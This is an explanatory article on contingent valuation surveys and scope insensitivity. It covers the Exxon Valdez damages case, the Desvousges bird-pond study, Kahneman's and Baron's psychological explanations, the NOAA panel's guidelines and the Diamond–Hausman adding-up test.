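# Contingent valuation and the discovery of scope insensitivity

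## How a contingent valuation survey works, and what the bird study found

Contingent valuation is a survey method for putting a money value on things that are not bought and sold, such as clear air over a canyon or seabirds saved from oil. Researchers describe a programme that would provide the good, explain how respondents would pay for it, and ask what it is worth to them. Economists trace the method to Robert Davis's study of hunting in the Maine woods in the early 1960s. By 2012 researchers had run thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries, mostly to help governments weigh a policy's benefits against its costs (Richard Carson, *Contingent Valuation*, 2012).

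In experiments in the early 1990s that grew out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, people asked to value the rescue of 200,000 birds named about the same sums as people asked to value the rescue of 2,000. This pattern, in which stated value changes little or not at all when the quantity of the good changes greatly, is called scope insensitivity or scope neglect.

### Values that leave no trace in a market

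Some of the harm from an oil spill is easy to price. Fishermen lose a catch that had a market price, and motels lose guests. Even the losses of swimmers and anglers show up indirectly in market data. But people may also care about a coast they will never see. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, in the magazine Resources, gives the example of Prince William Sound in Alaska, whose wildlife and scenery matter to people who don't plan to go there, perhaps because they want future generations to have it. Economists call this passive-use value, nonuse value or existence value. John Krutilla drew attention to it in 1967. It is hard to measure because nobody buys anything, travels anywhere or moves house because of it, so it leaves no "behavioral trails" for an economist to follow, as Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) put it in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*.

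US law nevertheless allowed the public to recover them. *Natural Resources* (Breedlove 1999), a background paper for Congress, describes how this came about. The Superfund law of 1980 let governments claim damages for harm to natural resources, and the Department of the Interior wrote the rules for measuring it. Those rules allowed existence values to be counted only where no use value could be found. Ten states and three environmental groups sued, and in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989) a federal appeals court struck down the ranking that put market values first. Industry had also sued, to keep contingent valuation out entirely, and lost. The court allowed survey answers to count towards the damages a company had to pay, provided that the method was properly applied and upward biases were removed. A year later the Oil Pollution Act gave the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration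 (NOAA) the job of writing damage rules for oil spills.

### From a question to a national total

A contingent valuation survey tries to measure willingness to pay (WTP), the most money that a person or household would give up to get a stated benefit or avoid a stated harm. For a spill that has already happened, the correct measure is, strictly, the smallest compensation that each person harmed would accept for the loss. Almost no survey asks for this because, according to Arrow and Solow's panel, researchers feared unrealistically high answers. Income limits what a household can pay but not what it can demand. Surveys therefore describe a programme to prevent the next accident and ask what people would pay for it. The panel called this the conservative choice, since people should demand at least as much to accept a loss as they would pay to prevent it. Carson cites theoretical work by Michael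 Hanemann showing that the two amounts can differ greatly for a public good with few substitutes.

There are two main ways to put the question. An open-ended question asks the respondent to name a maximum amount, and the researcher averages the answers. A referendum question, also called dichotomous choice, names a price and asks for a yes or no vote. Each respondent sees one price, drawn at random from a short list, so a single vote reveals only whether that household's WTP lies above or below the price. The researcher has to recover the mean from the share of people who vote yes at each price. If P(t) is the share who would accept price t, then

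mean WTP = ∫ P(t) dt, taken from t = 0 upwards.

A household that would pay $70 votes yes at every price up to $70 and no above it, so the area under its own curve is 70. Averaging over households gives the formula for the mean. The median is the price at which half the sample votes yes. Estimating the mean this way takes more people, and the result depends heavily on how many of them still accept the highest prices.

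The last step is to multiply the mean willingness to pay per household by the number of households. If the mean is $30 and the country has 100 million households, the total is $3 billion. Arrow and Solow's panel noted that surveys frequently produced means of $20 to $50, which is why totals can exceed $1 billion. With 100 million households, an error of $10 in the mean changes the total by $1 billion. Because the number of households is fixed, the total can grow with the size of the harm only if the mean does.

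### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) delivered to its Attorney General as *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. They estimated that the American public was willing to pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. A later estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation in the Sound at $4 million, so nearly all the value at stake was passive-use value. By Carson's account, the state showed Exxon the results and the two sides settled for roughly $3 billion, of which about $1 billion was for natural resource damages and the rest was Exxon's spending on response and restoration.

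Within weeks of the spill, Exxon retained its own economists, William Desvousges and Richard Dunford of the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina. It later invited the economists on its side to propose studies of how well surveys measure nonuse values. After the settlement, as Choices (1993) recounts, Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute hired a consulting firm, Cambridge Economics. Exxon's researchers presented their work at the firm's symposium in April 1992, where Desvousges reported some of the bird results.

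### The bird study

In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people would pay more to save more birds, as they should if they value saving them. This was a scope test, in which separate groups each value a different quantity.

The team asked about birds dying in waste-oil ponds instead of the Exxon Valdez spill, which people had strong feelings about. A newspaper report had claimed that the ponds killed more birds than the spill. Drilling companies in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico kept over 250,000 of these ponds, and birds on the Central Flyway, a migration route used by about 8.5 million waterfowl, landed on them and drowned. The questionnaire described a proposed federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. The number of deaths the rule would prevent each year was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000,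 depending on the version. Estimates of the birds killed in oil spills covered about the same range, from the Arthur Kill pipeline leak of 1990 (up to 2,000) to the Exxon Valdez (260,000 or more).

Before the main survey, the team tested drafts on 199 people. Drawings of the nets confused people, so the team dropped them. Some people worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the team added that the ponds were in remote areas. Many guessed what the nets would cost, so the team added a sentence in bold type asking respondents what the birds were worth to them instead.

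The survey ran in May and June 1991 at two shopping malls, one in the southern suburbs of Atlanta and the other in Gainesville, Georgia, a more rural area to the north. Georgia lies outside the flyway, so few respondents would ever hunt or watch these birds, and their answers would mostly express passive-use value. Recruiters stopped adults who were not full-time students and gave each one a version at random. The three groups had 398, 408 and 399 people. Respondents filled in the booklet themselves, which took 10 to 12 minutes on average.

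They read that oil companies would pass on the cost of the nets, making petroleum and most other things more expensive. The booklet told them to think about their income, their expenses and other uses for the money. They then answered an open-ended question about "the most that your household would agree to pay" annually, through those higher prices, so that nets could save about 2,000 (or 20,000, or 200,000) waterfowl a year. The wording avoids "willing to pay" because that phrase had confused people in the trials.

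The team excluded 350 of the 1,205 respondents, or 29 per cent. Of these, 206 gave no number and 95 wrote zero as a protest, for example because they thought households should not have to pay. Another 18 named sums above a quarter of their income, including one of $12,000, and a statistical screen removed 31 outliers, almost all of $1,000 or more. That left 855 answers, including 146 genuine zeros.

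| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean WTP per year | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard deviation | $187 | $132 | $166 |
| Modelled mean, linear (standard error) | $59 (11) | $59 (7) | $71 (10) |
| Modelled mean, log (standard error) | $81 (16) | $80 (16) | $123 (29) |

The means differ only slightly across the versions, and the medians are the same. Two tests that assume nothing about the shape of the distributions found no significant difference between any pair.

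Scope elasticity puts a number on this. It is the percentage change in WTP for each one per cent change in quantity, so that 0 means no response and 1 means a proportional one. Between two points it is the logarithm of the ratio of the values divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. For the smallest and largest bird programmes,

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02.

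At that rate, doubling the number of birds raises an $80 answer to about $81. A proportional response to a hundredfold increase would have been $8,000 a year, which nobody expects, because budgets are limited and a second thousand birds may well matter less than the first. But 0.02 is very close to zero. A rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the standard deviations in the table, runs from about −0.06 to 0.10. Even at the upper end, a hundredfold increase in birds raises the mean by only a little more than half.

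If a court projected the Georgia mall shoppers' answers to 100 million households to settle a damage claim, the results would be strange. The smallest programme would be worth $8 billion a year, or $4 million a bird, and the largest $8.8 billion, or $44,000 a bird. The shoppers do not represent the country, and the team never meant to project their answers.

### What complicates the result

"No difference" slightly overstates the result. The team also fitted regression models that adjust for who was in each group and allow for the many answers of exactly zero. The linear model treats WTP as independent of income, and the log model lets it rise in proportion to income. In the linear model, the 200,000-bird mean is $12 above the other two, well within the margin of error. In the log model, it is more than $40 above them, and the monograph marks both of the log model's gaps as significant at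 the 10 per cent level on a one-sided test. That is a lenient standard, and the comparison with 2,000 birds narrowly misses it (z = 1.26, against a usual cut-off of 1.28). Desvousges and colleagues preferred the linear model because it fitted the data better. Even the log model implies an elasticity of only about 0.09 with respect to the number of birds.

A footnote in the monograph estimates that, if the linear means and their spread stayed the same, the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds would become significant with about 1,000 people per version, and the difference between 20,000 and 200,000 with about 700. The models had roughly 265 per version. The study could therefore have missed a real increase of $12 that a larger study might have found. But it was very unlikely to have missed an increase as large as most people would expect from a hundredfold change in the number of birds.

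A more serious objection is that the booklets' wording hid how much the programmes differed in scale. Beside the number of deaths, each booklet gave the share of the flyway's birds this represented. For 2,000 birds this was "much less than 1 percent", for 20,000 "less than 1 percent", and for 200,000 "about 2 percent". Someone who went by these phrases might reasonably have concluded that all three programmes did about the same small amount of good. The true shares are 0.02, 0.2 and 2.4 per cent, a hundredfold range like that of the numbers of deaths. The team had included shares because people in earlier focus groups kept working them out.

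Desvousges and colleagues foresaw a version of this complaint, that people might place almost the same value on any loss confined to so small a part of the population. They replied that, if so, the method is of no use for the many accidents that harm only a small part of a wildlife population, and that the numbers of birds in their study matched three very different spills. The reply is fair as a point about damage claims, but it does not settle whether respondents ignored the number of birds or were told, in effect, that it hardly varied. The design cannot separate the two explanations because every booklet gave both the number of birds and their share of the population. The objection also does not explain why the answers were so high. If people were judging by share, $80 a year is a lot to pay for much less than one per cent of the population. Arrow and colleagues mentioned the objection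 and still thought that the result raised serious questions about how rational the answers were.

The bird study's mall setting has also drawn criticism. Carson, who led the Alaska study, contrasts good practice with the popular image of a researcher stopping people in a mall to ask about a sea otter. His own team's questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps and photographs. The bird study did assign people to versions at random, which matters more for comparing the versions than whether shoppers resemble the nation. It is harder to know whether people filling in a booklet on a mall bench noticed the number of birds.

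### The companion experiment on oil spills

The same monograph reports a second experiment, with 1,607 people at the same malls, that does not depend on small percentages. One version offered local response centres at every port that handled oil, which would prevent 90 per cent of the environmental damage from spills under 50,000 gallons. The other added regional centres to the local ones, which would also prevent 75 per cent of the damage from larger spills. The bigger programme includes everything in the smaller one, so anyone who values protection from large spills should be willing to pay more for it.

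In the open-ended format, respondents asked about all spills offered less than those asked about small spills only. The mean was $144 a year for small spills only (275 usable answers) and $95 for all spills (282). The median was $50 in both groups, so the gap comes mainly from the large answers. A test that compares only the rank order of the answers gives weaker evidence of a reversal (p = 0.08) than one that compares their actual sizes (p = 0.002). The results show no sign of the increase that the theory requires, though it would be rash to conclude that people prefer less protection.

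The referendum format, in which respondents voted on one of six prices between $10 and $1,000, showed no significant difference between the small-spills and all-spills groups. The linear model put the means at $240 for small spills and $354 for all spills, which is the expected direction, but the standard errors were $85 and $126, so the test could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The problem was the high share of yes votes at $1,000 a year, which was 30 per cent in the small-spills group and 38 per cent in the all-spills group. Only about 3 per cent of people who answered the open-ended question named that much. Because the mean is the area under the curve of yes votes against price, the votes at $1,000 dominate it. When the team left out everyone who had seen that price, the estimate for all spills fell from $436 to $125 in samples of equal size.

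Exxon funded all of this work, and Desvousges and his coauthors knew that some readers would discount it as a result. They wrote in 1992 that they had initially thought careful, well-funded surveys could measure nonuse values. Desvousges went further in a preface to the 2010 edition, recalling that he had expected the bird survey to pass "such a simple test". As an author looking back after almost twenty years, he is not an impartial witness, but nothing in the design obviously guaranteed failure, except perhaps the percentages. He had also expected the oil-spill comparison to attract the most attention, but wrote that it went "virtually unnoticed".

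## Why stated values ignore quantity

The bird study had a forerunner in a telephone survey that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch were running in Toronto. Kahneman described it at a 1984 US Environmental Protection Agency workshop on contingent valuation, and his comments appeared in Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze's *Valuing Environmental Goods* (1986). The survey asked separate groups whether they would pay an extra tax to preserve fishing by cleaning up the lakes of the Muskoka region, of the Haliburton region, or of all Ontario. Whether the tax was $25, $50 or $100, nearly the same share of people agreed to pay for one region as for the whole province.

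Kahneman asked his audience to imagine that the same curves showed the demand for apples, for shoes, and for a package of both. People should pay roughly the sum of the two prices for the package, unless either item alone is as good as the pair. He called the Ontario pattern "symbolic demand", since a small flag can be as good a symbol as a large one. Torontonians would also pay to clean up lakes in British Columbia, so they were not thinking of their own fishing trips. He thought they were answering a question about how much they cared about fish in lakes, and expressing the strength of that feeling in dollars. He expected willingness to pay for saving human lives to be largely independent of the number saved, too.

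The evidence was thin, as Kahneman showed a graph but no statistical test. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, estimated from the graph that people would pay 50 per cent more for all of Ontario than for Muskoka. That is a small difference between a province and one corner of it, but it is larger than the "only slightly higher" amount that Kahneman and Knetsch later reported and textbooks repeated.

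### Goods inside other goods

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, reported a fuller experiment, also by telephone. One group stated its WTP for a broad class of "environmental services". These people then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and trained personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness and a third heard only about rescue equipment and personnel. Carson reprints the results:

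| | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78) | Group 3 (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services, mean (median) | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The table shows two patterns, both called the embedding effect. In perfect embedding, people value the part like the whole. The three groups' opening answers were similar, at $136, $152 and $123, although each good supposedly contained the next. The bottom row shows regular embedding. People who heard about rescue equipment alone valued it at $123, but those who reached it by dividing up a larger sum valued it at only $14. An Exxon-sponsored study by Kemp and Maxwell found a much bigger drop, from $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska on its own to 29 cents as a share of what people would pay for environmental programmes in general.

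Most economists were untroubled by regular embedding. Someone who has just paid for a broad package has less money left and already has substitutes for any single item in it, so the item should be worth less to them. V. Kerry Smith, who criticised the experiment severely, accepted this reasoning, as does Carson. The size of the drop is harder to explain this way. A household that has pledged $136 is hardly poorer, so the other environmental services would have to be very close substitutes for rescue equipment to account for the drop. Kahneman and Knetsch's simpler explanation was that people name about the same total whatever the package contains, so each part can get only a small share.

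The dispute is therefore mainly about perfect embedding, which the experiment was poorly designed to test. Smith and another economist, Glenn Harrison, pointed out that people who heard the words "environmental services" had little reason to think of the disaster programme that interviewers described at length to the second group. If they didn't, the $136 and the $152 are prices for different things. The objection does not apply to the comparison between disaster preparedness and rescue equipment, but there the mean fell from $152 to $123 and the median halved, which Carson counts as the expected response. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the differences between the opening means were not statistically significant. The experiment clearly shows regular embedding, but it is poor evidence that people ignore scope altogether.

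### The purchase of moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people answering these surveys state what they would pay for moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having contributed to something worthwhile. They borrowed the term "warm glow" from the economist James Andreoni, who had used it to explain why people give to causes that the government already funds. This feeling comes from giving, so it need not grow with the number of lakes. To support this, they asked people to rate how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes. The causes with the highest ratings also tended to attract the most money.

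Harrison replied, "I call my utility 'jolly,'" a line that became famous among economists. He argued that every purchase brings some satisfaction, and that renaming it rules out no observable behaviour. Carson adds that economists do not inquire into motives, so long as people understand what they are buying and would really pay. These objections work against the label, but Kahneman and Knetsch also made a testable claim, that the satisfaction hardly depends on how much good gets done. The ratings support this claim only weakly. People would presumably also expect more satisfaction from helping a cause they valued more, so the correlation fits the ordinary economic view nearly as well.

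Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, gives stronger reasons to doubt warm glow as a general explanation. If the glow of giving caused the insensitivity, people should notice quantity when they only rate how important a problem is and give nothing, but they don't. The insensitivity also shouldn't arise with goods people buy for themselves, such as a safer car, because few people feel virtuous about buying them. Yet when Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked about car safety devices, people offered only about 20 per cent more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

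### Answers as expressions of attitude

Kahneman moved to a broader account in which moral satisfaction is one of several ways to express the same attitude. For *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum in the summer of 1991. They presented 37 public problems as newspaper headlines, most with a one-sentence remedy. Some visitors said how much they would contribute. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem.

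The measures ranked the problems in much the same order. Willingness to pay had a rank correlation of 0.84 with political support and 0.76 with importance, although the people who rated importance were not shown a remedy. Kahneman and Ritov concluded that a dollar answer mostly expresses an attitude to the problem, on a scale that may be arbitrary.

Unlike an economic value, an attitude need not increase when its object gets bigger. One headline reported that pollution threatened the fertility of reptiles on the Mexican coast. Visitors offered an average of $3.48 when the headline used the word "reptiles" and $4.97 when it used "sea turtles", with answers above $100 counted as $100. Sea turtles are reptiles, so visitors offered less for the larger group. After another headline, about 20 leaking toxic waste dumps, people offered $20.00 to clean up all 20 and $21.00 to clean up four of them.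 People did respond to some differences between remedies. After a headline about toxic spills, 49 per cent would give something to a general emergency fund but only 34 per cent to a training programme.

Carol Nickerson reexamined the moral satisfaction evidence in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1995). She objected to correlations between group averages because they need not hold for any individual. Kahneman and Ritov replied that contingent valuation uses averages too. That reasonably defends the correlations as a check on the method, but it doesn't show how any one respondent thinks.

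The museum study also made it easy for visitors to think like donors, since they read two sentences per problem and imagined a voluntary contribution on a tax form. Kahneman and Ritov acknowledged that this differed from a full survey but argued that the burden of proof now lay with the method's defenders. The form of payment seems to matter. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested a psychological model of altruism against six WTP questions about environmental quality. The model explained the answers except where respondents would pay through taxes.

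### One bird stands for all of them

If WTP expresses a feeling, we still have to explain why the feeling is no stronger for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, proposed valuation by prototype. People who read about the oil ponds probably picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. Their reaction to that image determines how much they offer, and the number of birds has no effect because it is not part of the image. Kahneman and colleagues call this extension neglect and also find it outside environmental surveys. For instance, people who look back on a painful medical procedure judge it largely by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted.

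The account also implies that quantity should matter when something draws attention to it and people can tell whether a number is large or small. In unpublished work, Kahneman and Ritov showed the same people many species with different rates of decline and asked how much of a $40 environmental contribution they would divert to each. People diverted more money to species in steeper decline, but a steep decline added about the same amount for a popular species as for an unpopular one. Logically, the value of each animal should be multiplied by the number lost, but people seemed to treat the size of the loss as one more feature of the problem.

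Quantity also had some effect in Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell's study of chlorinated drinking water. A roughly 600-fold increase in the risk raised WTP from $3.78 to $15.23, a scope elasticity of about 0.2. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people could tell the smallest risk was tiny from its long row of zeros. By contrast, someone who sees only the figure 20,000, or only 200,000, has little idea whether that is a lot of birds.

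Valuation by prototype fits the bird study well, but nobody recorded what the mall shoppers pictured. The explanation is also meant for collections of similar things, and a package of parks, clean air and rescue teams has no typical member. For mixed lists, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the most valued item largely sets the value of the whole.

### What respondents said they were thinking

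David Schkade and John Payne asked people to think aloud as they answered the bird questionnaire with an interviewer in the room. In *How People Respond to Contingent Valuation Questions* (1994), they report that respondents built their answers from several considerations, including a duty to pay a fair share of the cost and a wish to signal concern about a wider set of environmental problems. They concluded that people construct a value when asked for it.

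Respondents who reasoned about their fair share of the cost could give flat answers even if they understood the numbers. All three booklets described the same netting rule, and nothing suggested that the nets would cost more if they saved more birds. Respondents who offered a share of that cost could sensibly name the same sum whichever booklet they read, but the sum would be useless as a measure of what the birds were worth. This does not explain the Ontario result, since cleaning up a province's lakes obviously costs more than cleaning up one region's.

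The wish to signal wider concern would also make answers less sensitive to quantity, because a person who is really paying for "the environment" has no reason to offer more to save more birds. Kahneman and Knetsch had found a similar problem in Toronto, where the share of people who would pay $50 to clean up Ontario's lakes ranged from 18 to 64 per cent, depending on the sum the interviewer mentioned first. Kahneman took this as a sign that respondents had no clear idea how to answer and would, in his words, "clutch at straws".

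The think-aloud sample had about 30 people per version. Mean WTP was $84 for 2,000 birds, $62 for 20,000 and $122 for 200,000. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference. Carson reanalysed the data using the logarithm of WTP and a one-sided test, and found that WTP rose significantly with the number of birds. His equation implies that the typical answer roughly doubled as the number of birds rose a hundredfold, an elasticity of about 0.15. The slower, supervised interview may have made people more attentive to quantity than the mall booklet did, but the sample is too small to be sure.

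### Limited budgets and diminishing value

In standard economics, weak responses to quantity can reflect real preferences for two reasons. People may keep a small mental budget for good causes and quickly reach its limit, or each additional lake may matter less to them than the one before.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his coauthor Joshua Greene tested these ideas against others in eleven experiments, published in 1996. They studied three forms of insensitivity. People may offer about the same for different amounts of one good, they may value a good less when it is part of a larger one, and their WTP for two goods together may be less than their separate answers imply.

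In one set of experiments, people said how much compensation they would demand for a loss instead of how much they would pay. Budgets don't limit what people can demand, so if budgets were the reason stated values ignore quantity, these sums should follow quantity closely. If diminishing value were the reason, the sums should rise even faster. Someone who cares most about keeping at least one wilderness would demand far more for the last of two than for the first, so the compensation for losing both should be more than twice the compensation for losing one. In three experiments, Baron reports, people asked for less than twice as much.

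Another experiment tested the same trade-off in both directions. Some questions asked what people would pay each year for a device that prevented 1 death, or 10 deaths, per million drivers. Others named a price of $50 or $500 a year and asked how great the risk would have to be before people would pay it. Suppose a driver would pay $50 to prevent one death per million but only $60 to prevent ten, because of a limited budget. That driver should then pay $500 only to prevent a risk far more than ten times as great as the one that justified $50. The answers showed no such jump. The trade-off between money and safety changed with the direction of the question, which should not happen if people are reporting a settled preference.

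Baron and Greene also tested whether people treat the question as a request for a donation, in which a larger gift buys more of the good and the quantity described is irrelevant. They told respondents that the size of the programme was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them would pay at least their share of the cost. This did not make the answers more sensitive to quantity.

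### Prominence

Baron and Greene favoured an explanation they called prominence, which Baron later called importance. In this account, people have a sense of how much a type of good matters, regardless of the amount, and they choose a sum of money to match it. Most people will say without hesitation that life is more important than money. If someone then asks whether they would borrow $100,000 to give a random patient one more hour of life, they feel tricked, because they had answered without thinking about amounts.

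In the most telling experiment, people stated what they would pay for each death prevented by a device that would prevent either 1 or 10 deaths per million drivers. They gave about the same price per death either way. Taken literally, this makes the larger programme worth ten times as much, which is perfect sensitivity to scope. Kahneman and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as a case in which a tenfold change in lives saved had no effect. Baron's explanation, which fits both readings, is that respondents named a sum that felt right for preventing road deaths and attached it to whatever unit the question used. Warm glow would have led them to offer less per death for the larger programme, since a modest total is enough to feel good about.

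Older research supports the same conclusion. In 1979 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to express the seriousness of various causes of death as multiples of a sum of money. The sum was $10,000 for some people and $1 million for others, but both groups gave the same multiples. In New Zealand, Simon Kemp and Katie Willetts asked people to rate government services by their total value or by their value per dollar spent. Both kinds of rating had a correlation of 0.55 with the logarithm of what each service cost, so people apparently made little distinction between the two questions.

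If people overlook quantity, drawing attention to it should make them respond to it more. Baron and Greene asked respondents what extra tax they would pay to prevent cuts in government programmes. Those who chose the percentage of the cut themselves, within a given range, responded more to its size than those who read it. The experiments also gave some support to the idea that people forget about related goods until someone mentions them. When respondents had seen a whole insurance package first, they valued cover for transplants and for expensive cancer treatments at $163 together and at a total of $165 separately. Without that context, the figures were $155 and $180. Forgetting other goods may therefore explain part of the embedding effect, but it cannot explain why people ignore the quantity of a single good.

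Prominence resembles Kahneman's account, since in both the amount people say they would pay expresses how much a kind of thing matters. Kahneman emphasises an emotional reaction to an image, while Baron emphasises a judgment about a category. Either would produce similar answers in the bird study regardless of the number of birds, and Baron and Greene's experiments do not distinguish between them.

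### What Baron thinks surveys can measure

The two psychologists differ more about the remedy. Kahneman and colleagues think insensitivity to scope inevitably results from how people make judgments, and they call it naive to expect "minor methodological adjustments" to cure the problem. Baron thinks it is too early to give up on a remedy. He thinks people do have underlying values, such as concern for the lives of wild animals, but often lack the information to apply them to a particular case. For example, someone may care about sea otters without knowing what an oil spill does to them.

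He recommends methods from decision analysis. Researchers can ask each person for WTP at many quantities instead of one, so that the amount is impossible to miss. They can then name a sum of money and ask what amount of the good would justify it. If the answers conflict, they can ask the person to reconsider. He is less hopeful about replacing open-ended questions with yes-or-no votes. In a large wilderness survey by Daniel McFadden, people who named their own sum would pay 57 per cent more for 57 areas than for one. With yes-or-no questions the increase was only 34 per cent.

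Other problems would remain even if respondents paid full attention to quantity. People often value a means, such as a regulation, in addition to its intended result. They also react to whether humans or nature caused a loss, even when the loss is the same. Some refuse to trade certain things for money at all. Baron suspects that these people are judging the act of trading rather than its consequences. If so, their responses don't show how much they value the consequences.

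## Whether the findings discredit the method

NOAA had to decide whether its damage rules for oil spills should allow contingent valuation. It asked a panel of six, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether the method could measure passive-use value reliably. Carson says that those who testified before the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies included Desvousges, Kahneman, McFadden and the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman.

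Arrow and colleagues accepted that people might well pay less for each extra bird, but they found a drop from a substantial sum for the first 2,000 to nothing for the rest "hard to explain as the expression of a consistent, rational set of choices". They gave two reasons for wanting survey answers to be rational. The first was that damage awards would otherwise be arbitrary. The second was that nobody can observe what people really pay for passive-use value, so consistency is the least one should demand before believing the answers.

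### The panel's rules

The panel's guidelines called for interviews with a random sample of the population, preferably face to face. Just before the valuation question, interviewers should remind people of substitutes, such as similar places that the spill did not damage. They should also remind people that paying would leave less money for other things.

The survey should ask people to vote for or against paying a stated price, as in a referendum, rather than ask how much they would pay. People rarely have to put a price on a public good, so their answers to an open-ended question are likely to depend on trivial details of the description. They can also name a huge sum to make a point, since they won't have to pay it. In a referendum, they have no strategic reason to misstate whether they would pay the stated price.

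The panel expected hypothetical answers to be too high, so when researchers had a choice between designs, it wanted them to use the one that gave the lower value. In one study it cited, more people said they would give money to maintain the flow of two Montana rivers than gave when asked for a real donation, although the amounts were similar among those who agreed to give.

The bird study broke most of these rules, since shoppers filled in a booklet and named their own amounts. However, a footnote in the panel's report allows convenience samples in preliminary experiments meant to detect very large differences, and a hundredfold change in the number of birds seems to qualify.

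The panel put the burden of proof on survey designers and listed five faults, any of which would make a survey's findings unreliable. One was "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The panel did not say how much responsiveness would be adequate, and economists were still arguing about this thirty years later.

Asking each person about several sizes of damage, as Baron recommends, is an easy way to get answers that respond to size. The panel rejected this because it would force people to avoid embedding without making their answers more realistic. Someone who has just priced 2,000 birds can see that 20,000 ought to cost more, and can raise the second answer. Carson thinks such comparisons are more informative than that. In a survey that Michael Hanemann designed, Californians valued three successive rises in the level of Mono Lake. They valued the second rise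 more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's tufa towers. People who automatically offered more money for more water would not have answered this way.

Despite its doubts, the panel concluded that surveys following its guidelines could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". Judges and juries would then hear arguments about whether respondents had thought hard enough about their budgets and about substitutes. Because market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, the panel also wanted the government to value a few reference spills, from small to large. People in later surveys could then say a new spill was worse than one reference spill but not as bad as another.

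### The argument that the preferences do not exist

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, rejected the method altogether, judging it unfit for both damage claims and cost-benefit analysis. They argued that because survey values cannot be checked against market outcomes, they are credible only if they are consistent with one another. Every survey they knew of that had been tested for consistency had failed. Defenders of the method blamed poor questionnaires, but Diamond and Hausman thought respondents had no preferences about these goods for a better questionnaire to uncover.

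The weakest step in the argument is inferring from inconsistent answers that respondents have no preferences, because a confusing questionnaire can produce the same pattern. Diamond and Hausman responded that one should look at all the surveys that test for consistency. That makes the dispute largely empirical, since careful surveys should fail these tests about as often as careless ones if the preferences are missing.

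Diamond and Hausman's premise that there is nothing to check survey answers against is true only of passive-use value. Economists can infer what a fishing trip is worth from what anglers spend on travel, or what clean air is worth from house prices. Carson and three coauthors collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour. The survey value averaged 0.89 times the inferred value, with a correlation of 0.78. Carson notes that published comparisons tend to show either close agreement or a very large gap, which suggests that researchers or journals select for those results. Anglers also know from experience what a fishing trip is worth to them, while few people have similar experience valuing a remote coast. The comparisons therefore do little to answer Diamond and Hausman on passive-use value, which was the kind at issue in the Exxon Valdez case.

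### The adding-up test

A scope test shows only whether people will pay more for a larger good, and Diamond and Hausman wanted to test how much more they will pay. Suppose one group of households would pay an average of $30 for programme A. Researchers tell a second group that the government is already providing A and that each household has paid $30 for it. This group would pay an average of another $25 for programme B. A third group, which values A and B together, should then offer an average of $55. If it offers $32, the survey passes a scope test, provided the samples are large enough to detect the $2 difference, but fails the adding-up test by $23.

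The requirement follows from the definition of willingness to pay. A household that pays the most it would give for A ends up exactly as well off as before. The same is true when it goes on to pay the most it would give for B. If v is the household's wellbeing and Y its income,

v(neither, Y) = v(A, Y − 30) = v(A and B, Y − 30 − 25).

The household now has both programmes, has paid $55, and is as well off as when it started, so $55 is its willingness to pay for the two together. Limited budgets and diminishing value can explain a weak response in a scope test, but they can't explain a failure of this test, because the $25 already reflects them. B might have been worth $30 to a household without A, so researchers must tell the second group about A. If they ask about B on its own, the separate values can add up to more than $55 even when everyone's preferences are consistent.

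Diamond, Hausman and Leonard's *Does Contingent Valuation Measure Preferences?* (1993), based on research for Exxon, applied the test to wilderness areas in four Rocky Mountain states. The researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to keep one area, or several, from development. They varied how many other areas respondents should regard as already lost, so that they could compare the value of protecting areas one at a time with the value of protecting them together. The separate values added up to significantly more than the joint value, so the survey failed the test.

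Carson objects that these comparisons depend on assumptions about which areas respondents thought were already lost, and he points to one in the same data that doesn't. People would pay $28.54 to protect the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness, which has about a tenth of the total acreage, and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. That is a clear response to scope, with an elasticity of about 0.44 with respect to acreage. Data collected for Exxon can therefore pass a scope test and fail an adding-up test, so the result depends heavily on which test is used.

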